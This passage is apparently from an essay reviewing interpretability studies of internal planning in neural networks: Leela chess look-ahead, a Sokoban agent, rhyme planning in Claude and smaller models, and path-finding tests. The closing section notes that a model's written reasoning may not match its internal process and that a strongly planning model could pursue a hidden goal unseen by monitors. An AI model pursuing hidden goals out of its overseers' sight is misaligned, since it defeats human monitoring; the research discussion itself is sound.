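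Even this doesn't establish that the network has a plan. Perhaps *u* only records that the bridge is closed, and the network tends to buy tickets when it is. Then *u* would predict the ferry trip and affect the purchase without representing the trip. The main alternative explanation for any apparent plan in a network is that a feature that is useful now may also predict what comes later, because both depend on the same facts.

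### Two turns ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search like AlphaZero's. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. On its own, the network processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability, and it still reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

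The researchers wanted positions that are hard to judge at a glance. They started with 900,000 puzzles and dropped those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, and Black has to take it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4, which is the only reason giving up the knight makes sense.

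Leela has separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could patch one square at a time. They made a second version of each puzzle with one small change, such as an extra piece. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's output but had little effect on the weaker network's, because a change to a simple pattern would presumably affect both.

Patching the square where the player's *next* move would land, h4 in the example, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so this reduction would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most influential of the 61 squares that had no obvious role in each puzzle. Patching that square reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 37%.

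They also trained a probe to read where the player's next move would land. It was right 92% of the time, against 15% for probes trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters, so the probe wasn't simply computing the answer itself.

The network therefore uses information about a move two turns away to choose its present move. AlphaGo's search compares several lines of play, but Jenner and colleagues followed only one and didn't test whether Leela compares more. They also selected puzzles that favour looking ahead, and they don't know what algorithm the network has learned. Leela was trained to match the choices of a search that people wrote, which a defender of the argument can count as human help. But those choices show only which moves the search preferred, so the network had to learn a way of reproducing them without the search.

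Leela sometimes finds the right move but plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move was the top choice after an earlier layer but not after the last. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. Repeating the tests by Jenner and colleagues gave similar results, so Leela was still looking ahead, but its late layers increasingly favoured safe moves over sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues altered its activity to counteract this preference, Leela played the correct move in 71.7% of these puzzles. The quality of a move therefore doesn't establish whether the network looked ahead.

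### An agent that taught itself to push boxes

Bush and colleagues studied an agent that learned Sokoban, the box-pushing game, by trial and error, with no search to imitate. It trained on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes and four targets. Its designers gave it no planning algorithm or model of how boxes move, but they did choose a layout that gives each square its own place in the network and repeats the computation three times before every move.

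For each square, a probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off it later in the game, and in which direction. Probes that used the agent's internal activity did far better than probes that used only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions based on internal activity form routes that mostly lead from boxes to targets.

These routes change while the agent computes. In one level, the arrows first followed a shorter route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. In others, they grew forwards from a box or backwards from a target. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps before its first move, the arrows became better predictions of its later actions. During training, this extra time began to help the agent solve more levels only once the probes could read its plans reliably.

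Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The agent normally took the short option. They altered its activity so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the first step of the long route read as the direction to go. When they changed the last of the network's three layers, the agent solved the level by the longer path 98.8% of the time and by the longer box route 80.6% of the time, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random changes of similar strength. Changing the first layer was less effective for boxes, at 56.2% against 31.5% for random changes.

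The researchers changed what the network represented about squares the agent hadn't reached, and the agent took the route they had specified. A habit of moving towards the nearest box would not explain this. However, they repeated the "never" signal at every step, so the results don't establish that the agent would have stuck to the new plan without it. Most of the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes from individual examples. Sokoban is also one small world with exact rules. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man too, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any environment.

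### A rhyme before the line

A language model produces one token at a time, so it might write most of a line of verse before looking for a rhyme. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first line of a couplet ended with "grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line had to make sense as well as rhyme, which is easier if you choose the last word early.

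The researchers broke down the model's activity into features, which are patterns that tend to occur with a recognisable concept. At the line break, before the model had started writing the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable in the middle of the line, so the planned ending influenced the words before it.

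The researchers then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about clouds and rain, the model with "green" inserted wrote a line about a wet, green world.

Other models rhyme without doing this. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller Google model, the same first line. The model completed the rhyme with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that encoded a later word and, when suppressed, would change both that word and the ones before it. They found none, and the features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached the last word.

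The same small model sometimes did plan when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item. After naming the list, it wrote a comma, which left room for an instruction about how to sort. A feature for the "1" in that instruction was already active (counting starts at 0, so 1 means the second item). When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. Of 60 tasks the model could solve, they classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the rest undecided.

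### Information that nothing uses

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) split planning in language models into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for the later one.

Their simplest test used the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model must already have selected "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. Removing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. When models had wrongly chosen "a", making these features five times as strong often corrected the choice.

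Couplets were harder for the models. The largest ones rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without any intervention. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, these models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had, so the models carried the sound forward with little effect on the words before the rhyme.

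*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguishes information that is present in a model from information that the model uses, the same difference as between *v* and *u* in the truck example. Ma and Rui tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break was good at predicting the rhyming word that the model would write about eight tokens later. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. So the models carry unusual information about later words when they write couplets.

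Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a run whose first line ended in a different rhyme, for example "fear" instead of "fright". In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines switched to the other rhyme, with a margin of error from 48% to 78% because the test used only five pairs of lines. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none switched, although changing the activity at "fright" itself was effective at changing the rhyme. Those models apparently retrieve the rhyme from the first line when they need it. The line break may contain information about the rhyme only because the network routinely copies information from nearby words.

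In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Patching only what these five heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break reproduced about 90% of the effect.

Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved steadily as the Qwen models grew, but size alone can't be enough, because Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme information at the line break and a Llama model more than twice its size doesn't. Ma and Rui don't know what else makes the difference. Their result for Gemma is weaker than Anthropic's for Claude, since they showed that the line break controls the rhyme but not that the model prepares the rest of the line for it. All these models are far less capable than GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results may understate what the best models of 2026 do internally.

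### Paths not taken

A good planner compares alternatives. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in small language models they had trained. In their path-finding task, the model received a shuffled list of links between numbered points and had to write a path from the start to the goal. Each puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common.

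They compressed the model's activity before its first output into a code *A* and a complete path into another code *B*. They then measured the mutual information between them, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

If the codes are unrelated, *p*(*a*, *b*) equals *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*), so the logarithm is zero and so is *I*. If *A* has two equally common values and each always occurs with a different value of *B*, *I* is one bit, using logarithms to base 2.

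On four-point paths, the activity of models trained on ordinary next-token prediction shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path they didn't choose as with the decoy. On six-point paths, that ratio fell to 1.45, and the share of puzzles the models solved fell from 92% to 60%.

The information extended further ahead in some tasks than in others. In an artificial grammar, where the next token depends mostly on local rules, the relation between the model's activity and its later decisions fell to about a fifth of its initial strength within ten tokens. In path-finding, the relation stayed strong. On the shorter paths, it was even stronger for the second intermediate point than for the first, as we would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal.

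Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't intervene on the models' activity, so their findings have the same weakness as a probe's. The models may have encoded that the other path reached the goal without comparing the two paths.

### Ruling out the closed bridge

Hanna and Ameisen give a simple example of why information about future output isn't enough to show that a model plans. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, its output is very predictable and a probe could read many later numbers from its activity, but the task doesn't require a plan. Similarly, a model that has just read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

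Interventions rule out the cases in which the network never uses the information, but they don't automatically rule out the closed bridge, where a feature describes the present and only happens to predict the future. One experiment in the chess study deals with part of this problem. Jenner and colleagues let Leela represent the player's next move but blocked information about what the moved piece could do from its new square. This reduced the log odds of the best first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they used, so the first move depended on the consequences of the later one. A very elaborate memory for types of sacrifice might still produce similar results, and that's hard to rule out completely without knowing the network's algorithm.

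The model could choose "an" before "accountant" without planning if its "accountant" features directly made "an" more likely through a fixed association. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening those features while holding fixed the parts of the network they normally affect. Most of the effect disappeared, so the features must work largely through intermediate steps. Another possible explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. But the larger models also plan when they choose between "is" and "are" before a number they have to calculate, and a phrase like "is 1" is not a single word.

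The inserted rhymes are harder to explain away. A poem about carrots might activate "rabbit" because of its topic, but the researchers chose "green" without regard to the poem, and the model usually wrote a line that ended with it. An insertion shows only what a model *can* do with such a feature, so it matters that suppressing the naturally occurring "rabbit" also changed the line. The Sokoban experiment is also hard to reconcile with the rival explanation, because the board stayed the same and only the represented route changed.

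The rival explanation is probably right about much of what language models do. In pre-training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still receives the correct "an" from the training text and continues from there, so its failure to prepare does not carry over into later predictions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own output and is rewarded for the result, may create more pressure to plan.

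### From a line of verse to a week of work

Leela's plans extend two turns ahead, Claude's to the end of a line and the Sokoban agent's to the end of a small puzzle. These plans are counterexamples to the claim that a trained network can't contain a plan that nobody wrote, but weak evidence about plans that last for days. In a game, the rules stay fixed and the network can represent the whole board. A week-long project involves thousands of steps, other people and facts that nobody knows at the start. A transformer's number of layers also limits how many dependent steps it can work through before producing a token.

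A model can go beyond that limit by writing out its reasoning. It can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue, so it can store a long plan in a file instead of fitting it all into the network's activity at one moment. GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games are an example. People can test a written plan by the same standard as an internal one, and more easily, because they can edit or delete the text and see whether the model acts differently. OpenAI in effect did this when it kept GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning instead of discarding it. The model's score on the games rose, though OpenAI changed how the record was summarised at the same time.

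However, the written reasoning may not describe how the model arrived at its answer. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. Internally, it had combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. A written plan can still be a plan even if it doesn't reflect the process that produced it. If a model writes down ten steps, follows them, and would have acted differently with a different list, then the list is guiding what it does.

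The mismatch matters more to people who read a model's reasoning to monitor it. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model with strong internal planning could work towards a hidden goal without writing anything suspicious. They saw little such complex planning in the Qwen models, and even the largest rarely planned more than a few words ahead. A model with that short a range would have to write down a plan lasting days, and people could read it.
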